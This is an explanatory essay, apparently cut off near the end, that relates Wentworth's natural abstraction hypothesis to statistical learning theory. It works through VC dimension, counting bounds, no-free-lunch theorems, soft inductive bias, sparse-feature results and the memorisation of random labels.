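# The natural abstraction hypothesis and why machine learning generalises

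## What the hypothesis claims, and what learning theory measures

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a fairly small set of concepts is enough to summarise the world for most predictions, and that many different learners, including people and artificial neural networks, come to use approximately those concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2021. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the positions of particles, so an AI system that used the same concepts would be much easier to instruct and inspect.

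The hypothesis also bears on why learning from a limited number of examples works as well as it does, an older question that statistical learning theory studies mathematically. If training a neural network in practice selects only among functions built from a small set of concepts, the theory predicts that the network will do well on data it has never seen. This reasoning combines three claims that are easily confused, though any of them could be true while another is false: that learners converge on the same concepts, that the set of functions they select from is small, and that they generalise because this set is small.

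### A gear and its summaries

Here, an abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what certain predictions require. Wentworth's standard example, from the essay *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a metal gear turning in a gearbox. Describing the velocity of each atom takes three numbers, so a gear with *n* atoms takes 3*n* numbers, and *n* is enormous even for a speck of metal. Neighbouring atoms vibrate in partly correlated ways, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so measuring every atom in one small patch would reveal next to nothing about particular atoms on the far side of the gear.

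The one exception is the average motion of the atoms in the patch, which, together with the patch's distance from the axle, gives the rotation speed of the whole gear. From the rotation speed one can work out the average motion of every other patch and, because the teeth mesh, something about the motion of the next gear. For predicting things elsewhere in the gearbox, this one number can replace all 3*n*.

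Wentworth leaves how temperature fits into this picture as a puzzle for his readers. One of them answers that temperature also summarises the motions of a very large number of particles in a single number, and that this number is enough to tell whether the metal will melt. Once heat has spread through the gear, a thermometer gives about the same reading wherever it touches. An observer can therefore recover both speed and temperature from many different parts of the gear, which isn't true of the velocity of a single atom.

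Whether a summary is good enough depends on the question. As Wentworth points out, predicting the sound an object makes when struck requires information about its vibrations, which its rotation speed leaves out. A chemist can describe a well-mixed solution with a few concentrations, but needs more numbers to describe a layer of oil on water. The argument for treating the gear as a single object is that a few summary numbers are enough to answer a wide range of questions about it, though not all of them.

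### Wentworth's three claims

The general statement comes from Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, who divides it into three parts and gives each a name.

He calls the first part Abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that is relevant "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. "Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by a long chain of intermediate causes. Noise and chaos are the main reasons to expect this. When balls bounce in a closed box without losing energy, any slight uncertainty about where they started grows until an observer knows nothing about their individual positions, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. The ideal gas law describes a gas using those quantities. Wentworth sees the same pattern across the sciences. Billions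 of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets consistent results.

These examples deserve some caution because several come from physics, where conserved quantities are common, and others come from engineering, where people build components to have simple summaries. Wentworth notes that designers of electronic circuits work to prevent unwanted interactions between the parts. A resistor's one-number description is therefore weak evidence that a forest or an economy has a short description.

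The second part, Human-Compatibility, is that these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, Convergence, is that a wide variety of "cognitive architectures" (kinds of mind or learning machine) learn and use approximately the same summaries. Such abstractions are called "natural" because the structure of the world would lead many learners to them. Later work formalises the idea as the natural latent, an unobserved variable that can be recovered from any one part of a system alone and that makes the parts independent of one another once its value is known.

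Wentworth regards the first two parts as empirical and the third as more mathematical, although he expected researchers to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove. In 2021 he thought the tools for testing the hypothesis were still missing. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether that information has few dimensions and whether people would recognise it. He would then train learners in environments with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learners.

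The statement does not specify how wide a "wide variety" is. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked which agents the claim covered, and Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question. This vagueness makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If two learners use different concepts, a defender can always say that one of them falls outside the intended class. If they use the same concepts, that supports the claim only for learners roughly like them.

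### A finer breakdown

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split the claim about learners into the four claims below. They treated the idea that the world permits good abstractions as background, and they separated the question of who uses natural abstractions from how to define them mathematically.

- Most learners use subsets of the same abstractions. One learner may keep track of a gear's speed and mass and another of its temperature, but none keeps track of the thermal motion of a particular atom.
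- The set of abstractions in use is roughly discrete. A learner could in principle track only a blend of rotation speed ω and temperature *T*, such as ω^α · *T*^β, and by varying the exponents one gets an unbroken range of slightly different abstractions. The claim is that learners do not scatter along this range. They use speed, or temperature, or both, with little in between.
- General-purpose learners can learn all of it. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of snow, but forms one from a few examples on first meeting it.
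- People and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. The converse is no part of the claim, so there may be natural abstractions that no human being has yet formed.

The breakdown shows that "convergence" can mean several things. Two learners could both draw on the common set of abstractions and still share none, if one learned speed and the other learned temperature. The claim about general-purpose learners is that each could, in principle, learn the abstractions the other uses. Chan, Lang and Jenner qualify this, because a very large system might track things in more detail than a human brain can handle. They also allow that learners with different aims and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of the same abstraction.

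### What learning theory measures

We need a few concepts from statistical learning theory to relate the natural abstraction hypothesis to generalisation. This section follows *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024), a philosopher's reconstruction of the theory's central argument. Like the paper, it considers only the simplest case, in which every object gets one of two labels.

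Suppose an engineer wants a rule that uses temperature to tell faulty gears from sound ones. She has records of 1,000 gears, each with its temperature and an inspector's verdict. A rule that gets 30 of them wrong has a training error of 3 per cent. But she cares about the true error, the rate at which the rule will go wrong on gears in general. If that rate is 5 per cent, the difference of two percentage points is the generalisation gap. Learning theory assumes that the recorded gears and the future ones are independent draws from the same unknown source, so its guarantees no longer apply if the factory changes its alloy.

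The engineer picks her rule from a hypothesis class, the limited set of functions available to her method. Here the class might consist of all rules of the form "call the gear faulty if its temperature is at least *t*". The simplest way to pick is empirical risk minimisation, which selects whichever function in the class has the lowest training error.

This method can select a bad rule. For a single rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that training error approaches true error as the records accumulate. But the engineer chooses her rule after looking at the records, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. Suppose a class contains 1,024 rules that assign labels by coin toss, and the sample contains ten gears. On average, one of the rules will label all ten correctly. Empirical risk minimisation selects that rule because its training error is zero,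 although its true error is about one half.

Uniform convergence is the property that rules this out. A class has it if, given enough examples, the training error very probably lies within a small distance ε of the true error for every function in the class at once. Write *E*(*h*) for the training error of a function *h* and *R*(*h*) for its true error. Let *g* be the function with the lowest training error and *b* the function in the class with the lowest true error. Then

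*R*(*g*) ≤ *E*(*g*) + ε ≤ *E*(*b*) + ε ≤ *R*(*b*) + 2ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, once for *g* and once for *b*. The middle step holds because *g* has the lowest training error. So the chosen function is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, and the engineer can find it without knowing anything about the source of her gears.

Whether a class has this property depends on how flexibly it can label small sets of objects. A class shatters a set if, for every possible way of labelling the set, some function in the class produces exactly that labelling. The temperature rules, for example, shatter a set containing one gear at 40 degrees, because a threshold of 30 labels it faulty and a threshold of 50 labels it sound. If we add a second gear at 60 degrees, there are four ways to label the pair. Thresholds can label both gears faulty, neither, or only the hotter one, but no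 threshold labels only the cooler one faulty. The class therefore doesn't shatter this pair or, for the same reason, any other pair.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For the threshold rules it is 1. If the engineer also admits rules of the form "faulty if the temperature lies between *a* and *b*", the dimension is 2, because the class can label any two gears of different temperature in all four ways, but with three gears no rule labels the outer two faulty and the middle one sound. The number of parameters in a model does not measure its flexibility. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have a single adjustable number α but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points.

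The central theorem of the field ties these notions together. For two-label problems, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and these are also exactly the classes for which empirical risk minimisation is sure to succeed, given enough data. The theorem has a quantitative version as well, which concerns sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. If *d* is the VC dimension and δ the probability of failure one is prepared to accept, the number required is, up to constant factors,

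(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many examples. At 95 per cent confidence, moving from a class of dimension 1 to one of dimension 1,000 multiplies the expression by about 250. A class with finitely many functions has a simpler bound, in which the logarithm of the number of functions replaces *d*.

The guarantee concerns only the distance from the best function in the class, and in a small class even the best function may be bad, so the smallest class is not always the best choice. If faulty gears are sometimes hot and sometimes unusually cold, no single threshold will separate them from the sound ones, however many records the engineer collects. Sterkenburg splits the true error of the chosen function into the error of the best function in the class and the extra error from failing to find it. Shrinking the class reduces the extra error but may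 increase the error of the best function.

Choosing a small class is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner with no such preference would have no grounds for predicting anything about a gear it had not yet seen. The theory does not specify which bias suits gears. On Sterkenburg's reading, all the theory's justifications are relative to the class, and the engineer has to draw on what she already knows or assumes about the world to choose it.

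### Two senses of "success"

In one sense, statistical learning theory is successful because its theorems deliver what they were meant to deliver. For simple methods with a well-defined function class of modest VC dimension, they give a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the field as the theoretical basis of many of the algorithms then in use. This kind of success doesn't depend on the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the theorems are mathematics and would be true even in a world without convenient summaries such as "gear" or "tree".

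The other meaning is that learning from data works in practice, and far better than the guarantees suggest. The theorems must hold for every possible source of data, including perverse cases that never come up. Sterkenburg notes that the resulting bounds can be much too pessimistic for real problems, and that David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro found in experiments in 1992 that far fewer examples can be enough. The gap is wider for deep neural networks. Sterkenburg reports that several theorists think the standard theory is not equipped to explain how such networks generalise, though he considers it unsettled whether the theory's core ideas will carry over to a successor.

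In the AXRP interview, Wentworth asks how many functions could sort one-megabyte images into those that show an apple and those that do not. His rough answer is 2^(2^1,000,000). (A megabyte is eight million bits, so the exponent should be larger.) Each labelled image supplies at most one bit, so singling out one function by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. He says a baby needs only one or two. The comparison is loose, since a baby has already spent months looking at unlabelled objects with a brain shaped by evolution, and Wentworth cites no experiment. Still, the arithmetic shows that anyone who learns the word "apple" from a few examples cannot be choosing among all possible classifiers. Something must have narrowed the options beforehand, and Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions did.

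Filan put this in the language of learning theory. He observed that neural networks can express a vast range of functions, and that the hypothesis could be read as saying they "tend to learn the natural abstractions, which is this smaller hypothesis class". The class that matters for generalisation would then be the effective hypothesis class, the much smaller set of functions that a training method produces in practice on real data. On this reading, the hypothesis is a candidate explanation for success in the second sense: a few concepts describe much of the world, and networks learn those concepts.

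In the same AXRP conversation, Wentworth neither adopted nor rejected this formulation. He turned to why training should favour natural abstractions, and granted that good performance alone does not force a system to use them. A system could scramble its inputs, contain only apparent noise in the middle, unscramble the results, and still behave optimally. Something else has to select against such systems. In 2022 he expected it to be some combination of breadth, meaning that small changes to the system's parameters leave its performance intact, and robustness, meaning that its strategy keeps working when the data change a little. He offered no proof of this.

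### What the argument needs from the hypothesis

Filan's suggestion depends most on the hypothesis's claim that learners draw on subsets of one small stock of abstractions, or at least on the part of that claim that concerns neural networks. It also requires that networks combine their concepts in a limited number of ways, because a short list of concepts can support a very long list of functions. For example, three yes-or-no concepts can occur in eight combinations, and there are 256 ways to assign a yes or a no to those eight combinations. None of the four claims of Chan, Lang and Jenner implies such a limit.

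The argument also requires the world to abstract well, because this gives a reason to expect that a small class of functions will include a good one. The theory leaves that to prior knowledge. Sterkenburg recalls Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that guarantees of this type depend only on the number of functions in the class, or more exactly on the number of ways they can label a sample. An arbitrary collection of a thousand bizarre functions would therefore have just as small a generalisation gap as a thousand sensible ones, but almost certainly none of them would fit the data.

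Discrete abstractions are convenient because one can count them and apply the bound for finite classes, but discreteness is probably not necessary. A continuous family can also have a low VC dimension. For example, some rules classify a gear as faulty when ω^α · *T*^β exceeds some limit. Their boundaries are straight lines when speed and temperature are plotted on logarithmic scales, and the class of all such rules has a VC dimension of only 3. Not every continuous family has such a low VC dimension, as the sine curves show.

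Human concepts enter the argument when people have written the labels. A network that learns to recognise cats can find a good function among those built from natural abstractions only if "cat", as human annotators use the word, is a natural abstraction or a simple combination of several. The argument does not need Human-Compatibility for a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature. Nor does it need, for any single task, the claim that general-purpose learners can acquire the whole stock of natural abstractions, because the network needs only the abstractions on which that task depends. That claim does give some assurance that a network will be able to acquire the right abstraction for a new task.

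The argument does not need different learners to converge. A network that always chose from a small set of concepts unique to it would have as small a generalisation gap as one that shared its concepts with every other network and with us, provided that its set contained what the task required. Agreement between learners also does not imply that they choose from a small class, since they might all share a very large one. Convergence is only indirect evidence that the class is small. If networks that start from different random settings and train on different samples of the same kind of data keep arriving at nearly the same function, they are choosing from far fewer functions than their architecture can express.

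## How a small set of learnable functions would explain generalisation

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument from natural abstractions to generalisation in one place. Filan's suggestion in the AXRP interview is a few sentences long, and Wentworth's claims are about which concepts learners use, not how many examples they need. The premises below are therefore a reconstruction that combines these claims with standard learning theory and fills in the missing steps for tasks with two labels.

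1. For the tasks people care about, some function of a few natural abstractions has a low true error.
2. The stock of natural abstractions is limited.
3. A network trained on real data ends up with a function of a few of these abstractions, combined in one of a limited number of ways.
4. The stock may depend on the source of the data, but not on which examples happen to be in the sample.
5. Training finds a function whose training error is close to the lowest available in this restricted set.
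6. If a set of functions does not depend on the sample, and is small enough for the sample's size, then training error is very probably close to true error for every function in the set.

If networks use only a few concepts from a limited stock and combine them in limited ways, their effective hypothesis class is small, so its functions have small generalisation gaps. The class also contains a good function, and training finds one that fits the sample about as well, so the network's true error will be low.

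Only the last premise is a theorem. Wentworth gives an indirect argument for the first in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which is that science could not work the way it does unless low-dimensional summaries were available fairly often. But a low-dimensional summary is not the same as a short list of functions, as the sine curves show, and Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis does not limit how networks combine their concepts.

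*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) cites Vladimir Vapnik's work from the 1990s for the general form of this explanation, which is that learners generalise because they use a class of functions with low capacity, meaning one that can produce few labellings of the data. Natural abstractions would add a reason why a network with a very flexible architecture might behave as if its class were small.

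### Counting functions

For a finite class, the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose someone wrote down a single function *h* before seeing any data. Each of the *n* examples is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability *R*(*h*), the true error, and the training error *E*(*h*) is the fraction of tosses that came up wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. The probability that they differ by more than ε is at most

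2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Now take a class *H* containing |*H*| functions. The probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most

2|*H*| e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (ln|*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n* ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap no larger than this. The guarantee therefore covers any function the learner picks after seeing the data.

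The formula depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so very large classes can still have small gaps. For the earlier example of 1,024 coin-toss rules and ten gears, the formula with δ = 0.05 gives a maximum gap of 0.73, and the rule the engineer would select has a gap of about a half. With 1,000 gears, the maximum falls to 0.07.

Adding up the probabilities overestimates the chance of failure when functions resemble each other. A threshold at 50 degrees and one at 50.1 degrees will nearly always be wrong about the same gears, but the sum counts them as two separate chances of failure. Bounds based on the VC dimension avoid much of this overcounting and also cover infinite classes. For a set of separate concepts, though, simple counting is good enough to show which premises matter most.

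### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, the world contains a million yes-or-no concepts and a trained network always computes some function of ten of them. There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to choose the ten concepts, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 123. Ten yes-or-no concepts can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 ways to label every combination, which adds about 710 to the logarithm. The total, ln|*H*|, is about 833.

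With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.09. With 95 per cent confidence, a network that got 5 per cent of its training examples wrong would get no more than about 14 per cent of new ones wrong.

The alternative is to count every function the network could express. If it has 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2^320,000,000 possible settings, and the same formula limits the gap to about 47. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, and the bound is useless, or "vacuous" as learning theorists call it.

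The table varies the assumptions but always uses 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence. A "weighted vote" gives each concept a weight and answers yes if the total for the concepts present passes a threshold. There are at most 2^(*k*²) such rules for *k* yes-or-no concepts (for *k* of 2 or more), far fewer than the number of arbitrary rules.

| Functions in the class | ln\|*H*\| | Limit on the gap |
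|---|---|---|
| Any function of 10 concepts from a thousand | 764 | 0.088 |
| Any function of 10 concepts from a million | 833 | 0.091 |
| Any function of 10 concepts from a billion | 902 | 0.095 |
| Any function of 20 concepts from a million | 727,000 | 2.7 |
| A weighted vote of 20 concepts from a million | at most 511 | 0.072 |
| Every setting of 10 million 32-bit parameters | 222 million | 47 |

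The size of the stock barely matters, since increasing it from a thousand concepts to a billion raises the bound by less than one percentage point. Doubling the number of concepts per function, however, makes the bound vacuous unless the ways concepts can combine are also restricted. The argument could therefore still hold if the world contains far more natural abstractions than anyone supposed, but in this form it would fail if networks routinely use dozens of concepts at once in arbitrary combinations.

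The bound is also only an upper limit. A network might generalise well for reasons that a count of functions leaves out, even if its effective class is too large for the formula to give any guarantee. The calculation shows that a small class would be enough to explain good generalisation, but we need experiments to find out whether class size is actually why networks generalise.

### The world has to fit the class

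A small gap does not mean a low error, since even the best function in a small class may be bad. The no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, show that no class works for every problem. Suppose gears can be hot or not, noisy or not, and worn or not. That makes eight kinds of gear and 256 possible rules for labelling each kind faulty or sound. An engineer has seen five of the kinds and knows their correct labels. Eight of the 256 rules fit what she has seen. For each unseen kind, four of those eight rules label it faulty and four label it sound. If all 256 rules were equally likely to be true, no method of prediction could beat a coin toss on the unseen kinds.

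Modern versions of the theorem show that for every learning method there is some source of data on which it will probably do badly but another method would do well. These versions don't rely on averaging over all possible rules.

These theorems seem to conflict with the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, which holds for every source of data. Sterkenburg resolves the conflict by pointing out that empirical risk minimisation takes two inputs, a sample and a hypothesis class. The guarantee is that, given any suitable class, this general recipe will find a function nearly as good as the best one in the class. Building in a particular class produces a method that takes only data. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to that method, and it will fail wherever its class contains no good function. On his account, the justification for the recipe is "model-relative", and no particular class has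 an absolute justification.

Sterkenburg doesn't regard this as a defeat. He follows a long tradition in the philosophy of science, in which he includes Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi, which holds that inquirers always start from beliefs they have no real reason to doubt, and that the useful question is how to improve those beliefs. He argues for choosing as simple a class as one's prior knowledge permits, because a simpler class comes with a stronger guarantee. Without the qualification about prior knowledge, this advice would favour a class containing a single function, which leaves nothing to learn.

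The natural abstraction hypothesis could supply some of that prior knowledge. Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, objected in 1999 that the theory promises success only if one of the functions in a small class turns out "by good fortune" to match the data. If the world abstracts well and networks build their functions from its abstractions, the match is not just luck, because the same structure in the world accounts for both the right answers and the network's concepts. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* makes the related point that one cannot separate what is special about neural networks from what is special about the functions they have to learn in the real world, such as smoothness and the way many tasks break down into a sequence of smaller ones.

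This is an explanation and not a justification. Sterkenburg draws the same distinction when he discusses why simple hypotheses tend to do well. Someone who doubted all induction would not accept the explanation, because the evidence that the world abstracts well comes from past observation. That doesn't matter much if we only want to know why networks succeed in the world as it is, but it does mean that the argument depends on facts about the world that learning theory cannot supply.

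### Choosing the class before seeing the data

The proof of the finite-class bound assumes a class of functions that someone could have written down before seeing the sample. Suppose the engineer trains a network that memorises her 1,000 gears and answers "sound" for every other gear, then declares that her class contained only this function. With |*H*| = 1, the formula limits the gap between training error and true error to about four percentage points. But the training error is zero, and if 30 per cent of new gears are faulty, the true error is 30 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to this function, because the sample determined it.

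The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks, by finding that a trained network relies on ten concepts and counting only the functions of those ten. The network learned its concepts from the sample, and another sample might have led it to others, so the count has to include every function that training might have produced from any sample the source could have supplied. The illustrative calculation therefore counts all the ways to choose ten concepts from a million, although any one network uses only ten. If each new sample led to an entirely new set of concepts, the class would be enormous even though each network looked simple.

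The small class of functions only has to exist and not change with the sample. Nobody has to be able to list its functions. The class can depend on the source of the data, so a network trained on X-rays may have a different effective class from one trained on holiday photographs. The source includes the labels, so the class may also differ between real labels and the random labels that networks can be made to fit.

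Training may sometimes produce a function outside the class. If this happens with probability η, the guarantee for the trained network fails with probability at most δ + η instead of δ. A class that contains the trained function 99 times out of 100 is therefore still useful.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world determines the set of concepts, so the set is independent of the training sample, as the theorem requires. This assumption is stronger than assuming that each trained network is internally simple. To test it, researchers would have to train networks on separate samples from the same source and check whether they all use concepts from the same set.

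### Preferring some functions without excluding the rest

A sharp boundary around the class of learnable functions is implausible, since no one has suggested a mechanism that would let a network use ten concepts but never eleven. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that one is unnecessary. He recommends a soft inductive bias, where the learner can express almost any function but prefers some to others when they fit the data equally well.

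Wilson's running example is fitting a curve with a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x*. The traditional way to stop the curve from wiggling wildly is to allow only low powers. Wilson allows powers up to the fifteenth but adds a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, because the higher powers would incur a penalty for no benefit, but they are still available if the data have a more complicated shape. He compares this method with unpenalised second-order and fifteenth-order polynomials on three problems, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised version does at least as well as both at every sample size.

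The matching theorem replaces the count of functions with a weighting *P*(*h*). Before seeing the data, one gives every function a positive weight so that all the weights together add up to no more than 1. The list of functions may now be infinite, provided that it is countable. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on it satisfies

*R*(*h*) ≤ *E*(*h*) + √( (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ).

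The proof is nearly the same as before, but it divides the permitted probability of failure δ among the functions in proportion to their weights rather than equally. Functions with larger weights therefore get tighter bounds. If all the weights equal 1/|*H*|, the formula becomes the finite-class bound, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). The 2 disappears because this version only covers training errors that are too low.

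For the invented stock of a million concepts, one could give the functions of *k* concepts a total weight of 2^(−*k*), split equally among them. With 50,000 examples, a network that learned a function of three concepts would have a true error at most 0.02 above its training error. This limit is again about 0.09 for ten concepts, and a useless 2.7 for twenty. Although all of these functions are available to the learner, the guarantee depends on the one training finds, not on the most complicated one it could have found.

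Wilson adds that the network itself need not use the weighting. Anyone can propose a weighting before seeing the data, and if it poorly matches the network's tendencies, the bound is loose but still valid. The premise that networks select from a small class can therefore be replaced with a weaker one, that training usually ends at functions given a high weight by a weighting based on natural abstractions.

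In practice researchers give more weight to networks that compress to smaller files. They train a network, measure its training error, compress the network as far as they can, and put the compressed size in bits into the formula. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of this kind for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With at least 95 per cent probability, the true error was no more than 16.6 per cent. This guarantee is meaningful because random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

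It supports the general idea that a network with millions of parameters can be simple in the sense that matters for generalisation. It is not evidence for natural abstractions in particular, since a file may compress well for reasons unrelated to the concepts people use. Given an agreed list of a million concepts, any function of ten of them could be specified in only about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Anyone can measure the size of a compressed file, but nobody has such a list of concepts, so nobody can compute the corresponding bound for a real network.

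### Learning a new task with known concepts

The argument also has a consequence for learners that already have the right concepts. A linear classifier multiplies each of its input features by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. With *d* features, its VC dimension is *d* + 1. Suppose a network has learned ten features from earlier tasks and only has to fit a linear classifier on top of them for a new task. The relevant VC dimension is 11, however many parameters went into computing the features, compared with 1,000,001 for a linear classifier applied directly to a million pixel values.

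The features come from earlier data and don't depend on the new sample, so the theorem applies. This could explain why a learner with good concepts needs far fewer examples than a beginner. It doesn't fully explain how Wentworth's baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. With a VC dimension of 11, a learner would probably still need about a hundred examples to reach an error of 10 per cent, even when a perfect classifier exists.

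The baby might instead be attaching a word to a concept it already has. Picking one concept out of a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits of information, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one. So to learn the word quickly, the baby must either strongly favour a handful of candidates from the start or learn something from the parent's choice of what to point at. A shared stock of concepts makes such quick learning possible but doesn't explain it on its own.

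If the learner has to work out which features matter, it needs more examples. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, come closest to a formal version of the argument, although they do not present it as one about natural abstractions. They assume that the world reaches the learner already divided into *N* features and that the right answer depends on at most *k* of them. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of examples a learner needs is

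(*v* + *k* log *N*) / ε,

where *v* is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any *k* features. (The formula has ε where the general one has ε² because it assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors at all.) The term *k* log *N* comes from having to search for the relevant features. For linear rules on ten features out of a million, *v* is 11 and the search term is about 138. With the constants from their proof, the class has a VC dimension of at most about 1,430, which is still some 700 times lower than for a linear rule on all million features.

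Unlike the standard theory, the theorem can also give a guarantee when the new data come from a different source. Suppose that the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog, but yellow in a new photograph. A network might have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it might have learned to do so when the pixel is red and swap the answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a rule that uses few features carries over to the new source if those features, together with the ones that really matter, have the same joint distribution there, even if everything else changes arbitrarily. The rule that depends on the pixel gets no such guarantee, because it uses a feature that did change.

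The number of features a rule depends on varies with the list of features we start from. Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which he invented in 1946, illustrates the problem. In the version Aaronson and colleagues use, it means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Aaronson and colleagues reply that "emeralds are green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date, so a preference for fewer features favours green. Goodman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that for people whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would need a date. The theorem takes the list of features as given, so it cannot settle the dispute. The natural abstraction hypothesis would settle it if the structure of the world led most learners to green rather than grue.

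The paper also considers the case where no list of features is privileged. A rule can then depend on any *k* weighted mixtures of the *N* features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. The VC dimension can then grow in proportion to *N* instead of its logarithm, which the paper shows is unavoidable in general. For ten mixtures of a million features, the search term rises from 138 to about ten million. Some restriction on how the mixtures combine is also necessary. In one example, the rule applied to the mixture is fixed (it outputs yes when the whole-number part of its input is odd), but the class still has infinite VC dimension.

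This makes the claim by Chan, Lang and Jenner that natural abstractions are roughly discrete more important. Allowing smooth blends of two features, such as speed and temperature, adds very little to the VC dimension. But if networks could use any blend of a million features, the class would be too large for 50,000 examples to give a useful bound. Restricting networks to a definite list of concepts would make the bound useful.

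### Kosoy's request and Wentworth's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research group on learning theory and AI alignment, raised the question of sample complexity in comments on one of Wentworth's essays. She thought his theory lacked a major piece, a proof that abstraction as he defines it is crucial to learning. She proposed proving this by defining hypothesis classes in terms of his hierarchies of abstractions and showing that a learner needs few examples, and ideally little computing time, to learn them. She thought the proof should also show that this efficiency disappears if one drops any essential part of his definition.

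Wentworth replied that this was "entirely the wrong question". He argued that many kinds of mind might not learn something even if it can be learned efficiently, and that they might still converge on part of the full class even if the whole class were hard to learn. He wanted to know whether abstraction is useful to a wide variety of cognitive systems whatever their aims, and acknowledged that no one had definitively answered that. He expected the answer to come first from measurements on trained networks, and proofs to follow. Kosoy was not satisfied, and asked how one could state the claim rigorously for any particular learner.

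Wentworth is logically right, since two learners can pick different concepts from the same efficiently learnable class. But his reply defends the claim that learners converge, which the explanation of generalisation does not need. That explanation depends on a bound on the number of examples, which Kosoy was asking for and which evidence of convergence, however strong, would not provide.

Part of her request cannot be met if efficiency only means needing few examples. Pearl observed that an arbitrary class of functions needs no more examples than a sensible class of the same size, so no definition of abstraction can be essential for learning from few examples. Her follow-up suggests a better standard, that a learner's assumptions should be rich enough to cover the real world and still permit efficient learning. She considers models with few states too poor, and the Solomonoff prior, which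 weights every computable hypothesis according to the length of its shortest program, too demanding in data and computation. Wilson is more favourable to that prior because his bound is tight whenever the function found has a short description. The two views are compatible, since no fixed number of examples is enough for programs of every length.

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues partly meets Kosoy's standard. It shows that a modest sample is enough to learn rules that depend on a few features out of very many. It does not derive the features from Wentworth's definition of abstraction, and it covers the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Trying every set of ten features out of a million would mean fitting about 2.8 × 10^53 classifiers, so a network that finds the right ten must be using a much more efficient method than exhaustive search. The theorem also does not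 show that training confines a network to such rules. That premise is unproven, and it matters most for the size of the gap.

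## Two results that seem to block the argument

Two papers cast doubt on the premise that training confines a network to a small class of functions. One reports that ordinary image networks can memorise random labels, which no small class of functions could fit. The other describes learners that are almost always right on new data, even though the smallest class containing the functions they learn lacks uniform convergence. We can account for the first result by letting the class depend on the source of the data. The second requires a larger change to the argument, because we have to apply the theorem to a simpler function that nearly matches the network instead of to the network itself.

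### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on labelled photographs, and then again on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one. They kept the architecture, training method and settings the same. Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, even though those labels contain nothing that could help with a new photograph.

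Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The largest used ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of errors without explicit regularisation (techniques, such as penalties on large weights, that are supposed to prevent memorisation).

| Network and data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
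|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.5 | 40.2 | 4.8 | 99.9 |

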